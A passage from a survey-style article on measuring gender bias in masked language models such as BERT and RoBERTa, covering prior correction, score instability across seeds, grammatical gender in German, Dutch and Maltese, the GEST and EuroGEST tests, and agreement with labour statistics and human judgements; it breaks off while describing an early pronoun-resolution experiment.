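The fall from 0.42 to 0.26 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), and the program's accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that BERT learns some of its stereotypes from how pronouns and jobs occur together in the text. The difference between 0.26 and 0.19 is not significant (p = 0.13). The training program also hid fewer words per passage for the new models, so the pronouns may not explain all of that difference.

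Some correlation remains even though the pronouns in the training text no longer depend on the job. One likely reason is that only the pronouns changed, so names and words like "waitress" still linked jobs with genders. Another is that the small program learned from OntoNotes, a separate collection of text that kept its original pronouns. The experiment doesn't measure the general male preference, because a correlation stays the same when every occupation shifts towards "he" by an equal amount.

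*Pythia* (2023) describes a similar experiment on a family of models that predict the next word. The researchers took saved copies of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of their training. The text and its order were the same, except that female pronouns replaced all the male ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%.

After the change, models of every size chose the stereotyped pronoun less often on WinoBias, and scores on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs fell too. The largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers on WinoBias to favouring the opposite ones.

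Part of this change could come from the general preference alone. The WinoBias score is the share of questions in which the stereotyped pronoun is more likely. If that pronoun is male in half of the questions, a model that always answers "she" will score 50% and look unbiased. Pushing every answer towards "she" could therefore lower the score without changing the differences between jobs.

But a uniform push could not bring the score below 50%. As long as a model leans more towards "he" for mostly male jobs than for mostly female ones, it will pick the stereotyped pronoun at least half the time. The largest model's result therefore suggests that its link between jobs and pronouns reversed, possibly because replacing male pronouns adds the most new examples of "she" to sentences about mostly male jobs.

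### Different preferences from the same text

If the training text alone determined a model's preference, models trained on the same text would all have the same preference. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same text, up to two trillion tokens. Each pair had one masked language model and one model that predicted the next word. The models then chose male, female or neutral pronouns for Winogender sentences in which half of the stereotypes were male and half female.

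Both masked and next-word models favoured male pronouns, the next-word models slightly more so, but the masked models chose neutral pronouns much more often. The larger next-word models also chose fewer male pronouns than the smaller ones, though the masked models showed no such steady trend. The training task and the size of the model therefore seem to matter as well as the training text. Some of the difference between the two types may come from the measurement, since Weller and colleagues had the masked models fill a gap but compared the probabilities of whole sentences for the next-word models.

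Even the random seed makes a difference. Among Sellam and colleagues' 25 original models, the correlation between gender lean and labour statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Part of this variation came from the small program they trained on top of BERT, but they attribute much of it to BERT's own training. A researcher who trained one model on each of two texts and compared them could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the text.

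### Should the prior count as bias?

Kurita and colleagues divide each probability by the prior to measure how much a profession changes the model's preference. They treat the prior as a distortion that the score should remove. In their survey of bias measures, Delobelle and colleagues contrast this with the RobBERT study, which shares two authors with the survey. According to the survey, the RobBERT study counted the prior towards male pronouns as evidence of bias, but not a link between pronouns and professions, because such links are normal in a language with grammatical gender. The RobBERT paper itself is less explicit and discusses both results under the heading of gender stereotyping.

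Correcting for the prior can change which gender a profession leans toward. Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.30, with priors of 0.40 and 0.10. Without the correction, "he" is twice as likely as "she", so the profession leans male. The correction divides that ratio of 2 by the prior ratio of 4, which gives 0.5 and a score of −0.69, so the profession leans female. Both results are correct, because the model favors "he" for this profession, but by a smaller ratio than when the sentence gives no information about the person.

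The main argument for the correction is that a strong general preference for male words can hide differences between professions. Without the correction, nearly every profession in a model like RobBERT would count as male. Kaneko and Bollegala make a similar point about StereoSet, which scores the words that differ between a stereotyped sentence and its alternative. A name like "John" may have a high probability because it is common in the training text, even if the model has not learned a social bias.

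The main argument against removing the preference is that people who use the software get the uncorrected output, so the preference can do harm even if it comes from word frequency. If a translation program turns a gender-neutral pronoun into "he" for doctors and nurses alike, its users read about men in both cases. Yet a model that gave "he" a probability of 98% for every profession and in the prior would have a corrected score of 0 for every profession.

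The two sides are largely answering different questions, and a researcher can report both numbers. But the correction also has a technical problem, because the prior does not measure the general preference alone. If the model's probabilities were consistent with each other, the prior would be a weighted average over all the words that could fill the second gap:

prior of "he" = sum over all words w of (probability of w × probability of "he" given w)

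Suppose only "engineer" and "nurse" could fill the gap, and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 for engineers and 0.1 for nurses. The two stereotypes are then equally strong. But if "engineer" is four times as likely as "nurse" to fill the gap, the prior of "he" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The corrected scores are then 1.15 for "engineer" and −3.24 for "nurse". The stereotype about nurses now looks almost three times as strong, only because the model gives "engineer" a higher probability than "nurse". A corrected score of 0 therefore means that a profession's gender lean is typical of the words that usually fill the gap, and those words may lean male.

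### How stable are the prior and the scores?

In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang tested how stable the scores are during training. They put 923 professions into "[MASK] is a [profession]" and calculated the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she", with and without the correction for the prior. They repeated this on many checkpoints from one RoBERTa training run and five of the BERT runs with different seeds.

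In the second half of training, the models' average prediction error had levelled off, but the standard deviation of a profession's uncorrected ratio across saved copies of RoBERTa was still between 21% and 95% of its average. At the upper end, a profession with an average ratio of 2 could easily lean male in one saved copy and female in another. These fluctuations had almost no relation to how often the profession appears in books, so testing only common professions would not avoid them.

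The size of the fluctuations differed clearly between the BERT runs when the score corrected for the prior, but most of that difference disappeared when the correction was removed. Tang and Jiang attribute this to the instability of a prior estimated from a single template, and they warn against relying on it too heavily. Estimating the prior from several templates should help, but testing more professions wouldn't, since they all share the same prior.

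The BERT runs also gave different scores for individual professions. Tang and Jiang averaged each profession's ratio over the second half of training and compared the results between runs. The correlation was typically about 0.60, so one run's scores explain only about 36% of the variation in another's.

This disagreement must come mainly from differences between runs in the scores for the professions themselves, not from the prior. Within one saved copy, correcting for the prior multiplies every profession's ratio by the same number, which leaves correlations unchanged, and the results with and without the correction were close. A score for one profession from one model is therefore weak evidence about what BERT learns from its training text. Averages over groups of professions should be more reliable because some of the errors for individual professions cancel out.

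### Reporting skew and stereotype separately

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues report the general preference and the stereotype as separate scores, so they don't have to choose whether to remove the preference. Skew is the average gap between the F1 scores for male and female pronouns. Stereotype is the average gap between the F1 scores for sentences whose pronoun matches the occupation's majority gender and sentences with the opposite pronoun.

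The smaller BERT had these F1 scores, in per cent:

| | Male pronouns | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| matching sentences | 69.3 | 31.4 |
| opposite sentences | 58.0 | 8.2 |

Its skew is (37.9 + 49.8) / 2, or about 43.8, and its stereotype score is (11.3 + 23.2) / 2, or about 17.3.

They also tried to reduce the skew by dividing by a prior. To get the prior, they masked both occupations as well as the pronoun, as in "[MASK] hired [MASK] because [MASK] was overwhelmed with clients".

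| Model | Skew | Skew, corrected | Stereotype | Stereotype, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 43.8 | 41.6 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| BERT, larger | 45.6 | 45.1 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 9.2 | 46.6 | 32.8 | 12.9 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 24.0 | 56.1 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| ALBERT, largest | 23.5 | 24.6 | 31.4 | 27.0 |
| DistilBERT | 61.2 | 53.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The correction barely changed BERT's results but made both RoBERTa models much more skewed. The smaller RoBERTa went from a slight lean towards female pronouns to a strong lean towards male ones. This is probably because RoBERTa favoured "she" in the sentences with three gaps, so dividing by that prior pushed its answers towards "he". Sentences with so few words left may be a poor guide to a model's general preference.

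The correction also lowered the stereotype score in five of the six models, but this doesn't mean their stereotypes became weaker. The score cannot show differences between occupations when nearly every answer is "he".

The two scores are useful for judging attempts to reduce bias. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues trained BERT further to predict hidden pronouns in OntoNotes sentences. They trained one version on the original sentences and another on the same sentences plus copies with the genders swapped. By their definitions, the first version has a skew of 57.2 and a stereotype score of 7.9, and the second has a skew of 49.8 and a stereotype score of 0.1. (Their text says that the swapped copies eliminated skew, but the published table has the two scores in each other's columns for these models.)

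Further training on perfectly balanced sentences therefore left BERT with a strong preference for "he", but a single score for stereotypes would have made it look almost unbiased.

### Comparing male-typed with female-typed sentences

Another solution is to compare two groups of sentences, so that the general preference cancels out and the researcher doesn't need a prior. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in a test called GEST. The test covers 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men, chosen with the help of gender experts. Professional translators wrote sentences for each stereotype, and 3,565 remained after checks.

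Each sentence is in the first person and reveals nothing about the speaker's gender, such as "I am emotional". The researchers put it into a template like "[MASK] said: 'I am emotional'" and divide the probability of "He" by that of "She". For each stereotype, they take the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. They then average in the same way over the stereotypes about each gender:

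stereotype rate = average ratio for the stereotypes about men / average ratio for the stereotypes about women

Suppose "he" is 8 times as likely as "she" in the sentences about men and twice as likely in those about women. The stereotype rate is 8 / 2, or 4, where a rate of 1 means no stereotype. If a stronger general preference doubled both ratios, the rate would still be 4, since 16 / 4 = 4.

Pikuliak and colleagues warn against reading the separate ratios as a preference for men, because "he" and "she" have different probabilities to begin with and there are many other gendered words. They accept only comparisons between the ratios.

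The rate was above 1 in all 33 English models they tested, 11 of which were masked language models. The ratios for the 16 stereotypes had an average correlation of 0.87 between templates. This is much better agreement than Seshadri and colleagues found when they counted how many traits leaned male, partly because a correlation isn't affected by a shift that applies equally to every sentence.

Multilingual BERT, which Google trained only on Wikipedia, had an unusually low stereotype rate for its size. In Tan and Celis's counts, Wikipedia had the largest general imbalance but the weakest link between jobs and pronouns, so we would roughly expect a low rate. The match is only suggestive, because multilingual BERT learned from many languages and GEST covers much more than jobs.

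The general preference for male words cancels out only if it affects both groups of sentences equally. If people who talk about leadership appear mostly in news reports, and news reports mostly quote men, "he" will be more likely in sentences about leadership partly because of where those sentences occur. Comparing probabilities cannot separate this uneven coverage within a subject from a stereotype.

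Because the stereotype rate removes the general preference, a model that always prefers "he" by the same margin would get a perfect score. When Pikuliak and colleagues tested translation programs, they therefore reported two numbers. Many languages require a speaker's gender to be marked, so the programs had to choose one for each sentence:

stereotype rate = share of masculine translations for the male stereotypes − share for the female stereotypes

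global masculine rate = average of the two shares

Programs with a higher global masculine rate tended to have a lower stereotype rate, partly because a high masculine rate limits how large the stereotype rate can be. If the global masculine rate is 0.9, the shares can be no further apart than 1.0 and 0.8, so the stereotype rate cannot exceed 0.2. Pikuliak and colleagues therefore advise comparing stereotype rates mainly between programs with similar global masculine rates. Ratios of probabilities don't have this limit, but users of a translation program usually see only the chosen word.

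## What goes wrong in languages with grammatical gender?

In German, the word for a profession usually shows whether the person is a man or a woman. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin". If a researcher hides the pronoun in a sentence about "die Tierärztin", the model can fill the gap with "sie" (she) just by following the grammar, whichever gender it associates with vets. English has a few such words, like "actress", which are useful as controls. Most German job titles work this way, so the test mostly measures whether the model follows the grammar.

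### How reliably models follow the grammar

In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) tested 60 occupations in German sentences such as "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass [MASK] an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that she does not work at weekends). They put different pronouns into the gap and recorded which one made the sentence most probable. For four masked language models and three generative ones, that pronoun was nearly always "er" (he) after masculine nouns and "sie" (she) after feminine ones.

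They then looked for stereotypes in the models' mistakes. In these tests, an opening sentence gave the correct pronoun, and one to five sentences about another person with a different pronoun usually followed. The occupations for which the models chose the wrong gender in one grammatical case did not overlap significantly with those in another. Some mistakes also contradicted familiar stereotypes, since the models gave hairdressers too many masculine pronouns and stockbrokers too many feminine ones.

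Mewes and colleagues' results suggest that stereotypes rarely override a clear grammatical signal. They conclude that more gender marking leads to less stereotyping, but when grammar determines the answer, a stereotype has little chance to affect it. The same model could still associate vets with men in a sentence that leaves the gender open.

### The 60 professions in German

Bartl and colleagues ran their test of 60 professions in German as well as English. They translated each profession into a masculine and a feminine form and matched the form to the gender word, as in "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, hatte einen guten Arbeitstag" (my mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work). The article "die" and the noun "Feuerwehrfrau" both show that the firefighter is a woman. They calculated the scores as they had in English.

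| Professions | Female words | Male words | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly women | 2.05 | 1.34 | −0.71 |
| mostly men | 2.14 | 1.46 | −0.68 |
| about half women | 2.14 | 1.36 | −0.78 |

In German, naming the profession made female words about eight times as likely and male words about four times as likely, regardless of whether men or women mostly do the job. The mostly male and mostly female professions differ by only 0.03 in the last column, compared with 2.17 in English. The difference between male and female words is statistically significant in all three groups. A researcher who tested only jobs done mostly by women could easily have reported this difference as a stereotype, but it also appears for jobs done mostly by men, such as roofer and bricklayer.

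Bartl and colleagues explain the higher female scores by *markedness*. German usually forms the feminine by adding "-in" to the masculine, so linguists call the feminine form marked and the masculine form unmarked. "Dachdeckerin" can only mean a female roofer, while "Dachdecker" can mean a man or, in traditional usage, a roofer of either gender. The feminine form is therefore the stronger clue to gender, but the masculine form is also a clue, which they believe explains why the male scores are high too.

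The result could also come from the word before the gender word, which the test left visible. In "Meine [MASK] ist Dachdeckerin" ("My [MASK] is a roofer"), the feminine "meine" already rules out "Vater" (father) and "Bruder" (brother). "Mutter" (mother) competes mainly with other feminine nouns, so a stereotype can hardly shift probability from women to men. Without the profession, "Meine [MASK] ist …" could also begin a sentence about an opinion ("Meinung") or a flat ("Wohnung"). Naming a profession rules these out and raises the score of every word for a woman. If more everyday things can follow "meine" than "mein", words for women would gain more even without the "-in" ending. The averages can't show which explanation is right.

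Some translations also changed the job. A phlebotomist draws blood, but a "Phlebologe" is a doctor who treats veins. The three groups are based on American labour statistics. These problems could make the difference between the groups less clear, but they are unlikely to remove it, since most of the translations are close.

### Which form of a job title to use

A tester can avoid matching forms by using one form for everybody. Delobelle and colleagues did this for RobBERT with inclusive forms such as "advocaat" (lawyer), following the European Parliament's guidelines on gender-neutral language. They dropped the few professions whose Dutch translation covered only one gender.

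Using one inclusive form for both men and women keeps the profession constant while the pronoun changes, as the test requires. However, if the inclusive form is also the masculine form, it can still favour "he". Suppose half of all Dutch lawyers are women, and writers use the feminine form "advocate" for half of those women. Women then make up only a third of the lawyers called "advocaat". A model that matched this text perfectly would give "he" twice the probability of "she" for "advocaat", even though the profession is evenly split.

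The size of this effect depends on how often writers use the feminine form, so it can vary by profession. If feminine forms are most common for jobs that women usually do, inclusive forms will make those jobs in particular look more male and partly hide the stereotype. The choice of form probably doesn't explain all of RobBERT's preference for "he", which also appeared when the pronoun referred to someone other than the professional.

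Masculine forms affect people too. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read about a group of workers and then judged whether a sentence about, for example, women could follow. English speakers relied on stereotypes, expecting beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, tended to imagine men even for stereotypically female jobs. An officially inclusive masculine form may therefore not be neutral in a Dutch or German test.

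*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticises a set of test sentences for assuming that every language has matching masculine and feminine job titles. Icelandic has few such pairs and generally uses masculine nouns for both men and women. Translating an English test into Icelandic by looking for a feminine version of each title would therefore produce words that people rarely use.

### Grammatical gender in word vectors

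Cosine tests have a similar problem, because nouns for things also have grammatical gender. In Spanish, the word for moon ("la luna") is feminine and the word for sun ("el sol") is masculine. Nouns of the same gender appear with the same articles and adjective endings, which can make their vectors more similar. A job title may therefore be close to words for women partly because it is a feminine noun.

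Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate grammatical gender from the gender of people in BERT-style models. They put about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for things into short neutral templates, then subtracted the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine ones to get a direction that should represent only grammatical gender. Removing this direction reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things by 96% to 99%, but preserved 76% to 92% of the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress).

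The two kinds of gender therefore seem partly separable. But "actor" and "actriz" differ in gender by definition, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stereotype about nurses or engineers could still be measured after the correction.

### Sentences that leave the speaker's gender open

A more direct solution is to avoid job titles and use sentences that fit a man or a woman equally well. The GEST test does this in English with sentences such as "[MASK] said: 'I am emotional'". The visible words give no grammatical clue to gender, so the model's prediction has to come from its associations with the statement.

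In many languages, the statement reveals the speaker's gender. "I am emotional" in Slovak is "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman. Pikuliak and colleagues use such sentences as *minimal pairs*, pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test. They hide the adjective and compare the probabilities of its two forms. This works if the hidden word is the only one that shows the speaker's gender. If a verb elsewhere in the sentence also had a feminine ending, the model could copy the gender from there.

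In tests of five multilingual masked language models in nine Slavic languages, most models had a stereotype rate above 1.2, where 1 means no stereotype. Multilingual BERT was the exception, with lower rates that sometimes showed the opposite of the stereotypes. The other four generally had higher rates in the Slavic languages than in English, so a test can still find stereotypes in a language with gender marking if the grammar leaves the choice of gender open.

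*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to English and 29 other European languages. Twenty of these languages mark gender on nouns, adjectives or verbs. Six, including English and Dutch, mark it only on pronouns, and four (Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish) don't mark it at all.

For the 20 gendered languages, they put each English sentence after "The man said" and "The woman said" and translated both versions with Google Translate. If the two translations of the quoted sentence were identical, they counted it as neutral. If the translations differed by at most two letters in one word, they kept them as a minimal pair. They discarded any that differed more, along with translations that an automatic quality check scored too low. The dataset has 14,538 minimal pairs in the gendered languages and 56,497 neutral sentences across all 30 languages.

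| Language | Statement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, neutral | "Ho fondato la mia azienda quando avevo 18 anni" (I started my own company when I was 18) | "disse lui" (he said) or "disse lei" (she said) |
| Italian, gendered | "Mi sono arreso/a facilmente" (I gave up easily) | "arreso" (a man) or "arresa" (a woman) |
| Finnish | always neutral | "mies sanoi" (the man said) or "nainen sanoi" (the woman said) |

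Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels. The Maltese translations were consistently poorer than the others.

Xiao and Li object that EuroGEST equates grammatical gender with social gender. That would be a serious flaw if the test used nouns for things, but the ending of "arresa" agrees with the speaker and so shows the speaker's gender. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge a narrower problem in some sentences about romantic partners, where the differing letters show the partner's gender because Google Translate gave men female partners and women male ones.

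### What EuroGEST found

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 generative models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and EuroLLM, but no masked ones. They calculated the average log probability per token of the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence and converted the difference into a share between 0 and 1:

masculine share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(feminine average − masculine average))

(The published formula swaps the two averages, which would give the feminine share.) They then divided the average share for stereotypes about men by the average share for stereotypes about women, so a result above 1 indicates stereotyping.

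These scores are not comparable with those from the original GEST test, which uses only the probabilities of the gendered words. If "he" is twice as likely as "she" in a ten-token sentence and all the other tokens are equally likely in both versions, the averages differ by only 0.07 and the masculine share is 0.52, although "he" has two thirds of the combined probability of the two pronouns. The general male preference also doesn't fully cancel out. Masculine shares of 0.55 and 0.45 in the two groups give a result of 1.22, but if the odds of the masculine version double in both groups, the result falls to 1.14. Small differences between languages may therefore reflect sentence length or the strength of the general male preference.

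The order of stereotypes by strength within a language is more reliable, and was similar for most languages and models. The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, tough, professional and leaders. Three of the 16 stereotypes, that women are weak and that men are providers and sexual, were absent or reversed in most languages. Stereotypes were generally stronger in larger models, and usually stronger in languages the model officially supports. Rowe and colleagues suggest that a model has to handle a language well to learn its stereotypes. If so, a low score may only mean that the model is weak in that language.

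EuroGEST's sentences are about traits and behaviour, so it doesn't replace a test of professions. A tester could describe the work without naming the job, for example by putting "Ich decke Dächer" (I roof houses) before "sagte er" (he said) or "sagte sie" (she said). The sentences would still be about professions, as in the German profession test, but without the gendered noun.

### When two measures disagree about Maltese models

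Maltese marks gender on verbs as well as nouns, and few researchers have tested models in it. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) studied BERTu, a model trained on Maltese, and mBERTu, a multilingual BERT trained further on Maltese.

One Maltese template was "Hu jaħdem bħala [MASK]" (he works as a [MASK]), with "Hi taħdem" for "she works". For "he", BERTu's top five jobs were doctor, teacher, carpenter, lawyer and pioneer. For "she", they were pioneer, teacher, nurse, secretary and doctor. "Teacher" is second in both lists, but the word is "għalliem" for "he" and "għalliema" for "she". A test like DisCo, which compares the words, would count this as a gender difference. A fair comparison has to merge the masculine and feminine forms first. Doctor then drops from first place for "he" to fifth for "she".

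They also applied CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 means no preference for the stereotyped sentences. For SEAT, they averaged the effect sizes of six gender tests. They used Maltese versions for the Maltese models and English versions for BERT and multilingual BERT.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | SEAT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.50 | 0.620 |
| multilingual BERT | 52.53 | 1.030 |
| BERTu | 55.40 | 0.530 |
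| mBERTu | 51.20 | 0.540 |

BERT is clearly more biased than multilingual BERT on CrowS-Pairs but clearly less biased on SEAT. The order of BERTu and mBERTu also reverses between the two tests, though their SEAT scores are too close to rank them. Galea and Borg conclude that models trained on one language are more biased than multilingual ones, but only the CrowS-Pairs results support this.

The two measures may not test the same thing. CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias. BERT's score here is higher than the 58.0% that Nangia and colleagues found for the gender pairs alone, so that score probably includes race, religion and other subjects. The SEAT score covers only gender, but it relies on sentence vectors, which gave unstable results in earlier studies.

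The measures also give conflicting results on whether attempts to reduce bias worked. After further training on English text with gender-swapped copies added, BERT's CrowS-Pairs score improved from 60.50 to 55.60, but its SEAT score worsened from 0.620 to 0.752. For the Maltese models, both scores improved after the same treatment, even though 25.5% of a sample of 200 swapped sentences contained grammatical errors. The program had replaced words from a list without adjusting the verbs that agree with them.

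## Do template scores agree with people, labour statistics and applied tasks?

Template scores agree fairly well with labour statistics about which professions lean male or female. They also agree with people on the direction of several familiar stereotypes, but they have predicted models' behaviour in applied tasks poorly. Meeting one of these standards doesn't imply meeting another. For example, a model could reproduce the share of women in every profession and still rank job applicants fairly.

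### BERT's word choices and people's

Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson (2023), in *What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?*, compared the smaller BERT with American English speakers who had taken part in two earlier psycholinguistic experiments. Both experiments had recorded the speakers' language choices and their attitudes to gender, so the comparison could show whose choices BERT's most resembled.

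In the first experiment, by Papineau and colleagues, 301 people completed sentences such as "Sally is a … from Utah" with "firewoman", "fireman" or "firefighter". Watson and colleagues divided most of the participants into progressive, moderate and conservative groups, based on a questionnaire about the social roles of men and women. They couldn't simply mask the job title, because some titles have more tokens than others. Instead they used Bayes' theorem:

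p(title given the sentence) ∝ p(other words given the title) × frequency of the title

For the first factor, they hid each of the other words in turn and multiplied the probabilities, as in CrowS-Pairs scoring. They then calculated the average log likelihood of people's answers under BERT's probabilities. A number closer to zero means a better match.

| Participants | Women's names | Men's names | All names |
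|---|---|---|---|
| progressive | −1.43 | −1.01 | −1.23 |
| moderate | −1.33 | −0.75 | −1.05 |
| conservative | −1.40 | −0.78 | −1.08 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that BERT's choices are most like those of people with moderate to conservative views, but BERT doesn't match any group closely. If the scores are natural logarithms, a program that gave each of the three titles a probability of one third would score −1.10 for every group. BERT barely improves on that for moderates and conservatives, and it does worse for women's names in every group. Its main error was choosing masculine titles like "fireman" for women too often. Watson and colleagues suggest that this is because those titles are common, though their formula also multiplies by the title's frequency.

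The groups' choices also differ in how predictable they are. For men's names, progressive participants split about evenly between masculine and neutral titles. Even a model that assigned each title its exact proportion as a probability could score no better than −0.69 on an even split between two titles, but it could score −0.50 on an 80 to 20 split. Some of BERT's worse fit to progressive participants may therefore come from their less predictable choices rather than from gender bias in the model. BERT fitted all three groups about equally well on six other sets of titles that have only two forms, such as "actor" and "actress".

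In the second experiment, by Camilliere and colleagues, 160 people rated how natural "they" sounds for one person in sentences like "My friend said they would be coming late to dinner". Watson and colleagues compared the ratings for 335 sentences with the negative logarithm of BERT's probability for "they", so a good match gives a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.59 for the participants least accepting of nonbinary people, −0.60 for the middle group and −0.43 for the most accepting. The last group had only 24 members, compared with 42 and 80 in the others. Averages over fewer people are noisier, and that alone weakens a correlation.

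Both experiments are about the choice between gendered and neutral language. They show that BERT responds to some of the same cues as people, but they do not show whether it has the same stereotypes about nurses or engineers.

### The Fill-Mask Association Test

*The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)* (Bao, 2024) uses fill-in tests to study the attitudes of the society that produced a model's training text. It reports 15 studies on 12 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT and two models trained on Twitter posts. Three studies test gender stereotypes that psychologists had already measured in people with the Implicit Association Test. The templates are fuller than those in earlier tests. For example, one study compares the probabilities of "men" and "women" in "Most [MASK] prioritize career goals" and "Most [MASK] prioritize family needs".

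| Stereotype | Effect size in the models | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|
| men and careers, women and family | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| men and maths, women and arts | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| men and science, women and arts | 0.32 | 1.47 |

The models and people show stereotypes in the same direction in all three cases. As with WEAT, their effect sizes aren't directly comparable, but the order is exactly reversed, with science weakest in the models and strongest in people. The table is therefore good evidence that the models contain these stereotypes, but not that a higher score means a stereotype is stronger among people.

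Bao also tested the method on 3,644 first names, for which the actual gender split is known. The models' preference for male words in sentences such as "The name of this [MASK] is Jackie" correlated at 0.78 with the percentage of men among Americans with that name, so fill-in probabilities can clearly detect gender when it is present.

The claim of reliability rests partly on agreement between templates. For 50 occupations, Bao used four: "The [MASK] works as a nurse", "[MASK] works as a nurse", "[MASK] is a nurse" and "[MASK] occupation is nurse", with a suitable pair of gender words in each. The measure of agreement was Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when all the templates give perfectly consistent results. For *k* templates with equally variable scores and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is:

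alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha was between 0.80 and 0.98, depending on the model. With four templates, those values correspond to average correlations between templates of about 0.50 and 0.92. Alpha rises with the number of templates, so a value of 0.80 can overstate how closely the templates agree. In the least consistent model, professions' scores in one template predict only about a quarter of the variation in their scores in another.

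Even so, the agreement is much better than we might expect from Seshadri and colleagues' finding that rewording can reverse a result. One reason is that alpha, unlike their count of male-leaning traits, is unaffected by a shift that changes every score equally. Bao also standardises the scores within each template before comparing them with other data. The four templates are also similar, since they are all in the present tense and about having a job. Bao's results therefore support comparisons between professions in similar sentences, but not the claim that a particular profession leans male whatever the wording. Bao lists the effect of phrasing as an open question.

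Agreement between models was weaker. For the occupations, the reliability was 0.28 for a single model and 0.82 for the average over all 12. This measure counts uniform differences in probability as disagreement, so it may understate how far the models agree on the order of professions. Bao recommends averaging over several models, which makes sense for studying society but doesn't help a developer who wants to test one particular model.

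### Matching the workforce

Bao's scores for the 50 occupations, averaged over models and templates, correlated at 0.74 with the percentage of men in each occupation in 2021 US labour statistics. This fits Bartl and colleagues' earlier contrast between mostly male and mostly female professions. The correlation was higher for static GloVe vectors, at 0.89. Among the individual models, the smaller RoBERTa reached 0.80 with every template, while one version of DistilBERT ranged from 0.37 with "[MASK] is a nurse" to 0.58 with "[MASK] occupation is nurse".

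A correlation shows only whether the model puts the professions in the right order. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, set a stricter test. They took lists of occupations from the national statistics agencies of France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, and combined them with 28 gender words and six phrases in the past, present and future tenses. They classed an occupation as mostly male or mostly female if one gender held more than 55% of the jobs, and as balanced otherwise. They then classified the models' average probabilities in the same way and calculated two scores:

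- The descriptive score is the percentage of predictions that fall in the same class as the official statistics.
- The normative score is the percentage of predictions that give each gender between 45% and 55%, whatever the statistics show.

These are the results for US occupations. The last three columns show which occupations the descriptive score comes from.

| Model | Normative | Descriptive | Mostly female | Mostly male | Balanced |
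|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 0.95 | 2.39 |
| BERT, larger | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 | 1.75 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.15 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Touileb and colleagues consider most of the descriptive scores adequate, but neither RoBERTa model matched a single mostly male occupation. Both rated almost no occupations as balanced, so they must have classed nearly all the mostly male ones as female. A program that always answered "female" would apparently also score 42.81, and the smaller BERT scored only half a point higher. The two French models, by contrast, matched only occupations that are mostly male.

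The smaller RoBERTa does very badly here despite its correlation of 0.80 in Bao's study. The templates and gender words differ, but a strong general preference for female words would be enough to explain the discrepancy. Suppose a model gives men 40% for mechanics, 20% for librarians and 5% for nurses. The order is right, so the correlation is high, but the model classes all three occupations as female.

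The normative and descriptive scores also set conflicting goals. If 90% of electricians are men, a model meets the descriptive standard by giving men a probability of 90%, and the normative one by giving them 50%. It can meet both only for occupations with equal numbers of men and women. Which goal is better depends on the use. A social scientist may want a model that reflects the workforce, but there is no good reason for software that ranks applicants for a job as an electrician to rank a woman lower because most electricians are men.

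A model can score well on matching the workforce and still express stereotypes, because a stereotype often exaggerates a real difference. If 60% of the people in an occupation are men, predictions of 61% and 99% men count as equally correct under the descriptive score. A correlation can also miss exaggeration, since a model that doubled every imbalance would keep the occupations in the same order. Researchers would have to compare the percentages themselves to detect the exaggeration.

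### Pronoun resolution in one model

Developers rarely use BERT to fill blanks. They usually add a small classifier and train it for a task, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers call a score from the model itself *intrinsic* and one from such a task *extrinsic*.

Kurita and colleagues made an early comparison of template scores with an applied task in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They trained a small network on BERT's vectors to decide whether a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage refers to one of two names or to neither. The training set had 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns. The network gave "neither" a higher average probability for female pronouns (13.9%) than for male ones (11.5%), even though "neither" was the right answer slightly less often for female pronouns (9.8%) than for male ones (10.3%).

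They then tested whether this happened more often in passages about male-typed subjects:

1. A program extracted 20 topics from the passages, each with a list of typical words.
2. For the 15 most typical words of each topic, they calculated the log probability bias score with the template "[gender word] are interested in [test word]", using "men" and "women".
3. They added up these scores, weighted by the importance of each word, to get a score for the topic, and combined the topic scores into a score for each passage.
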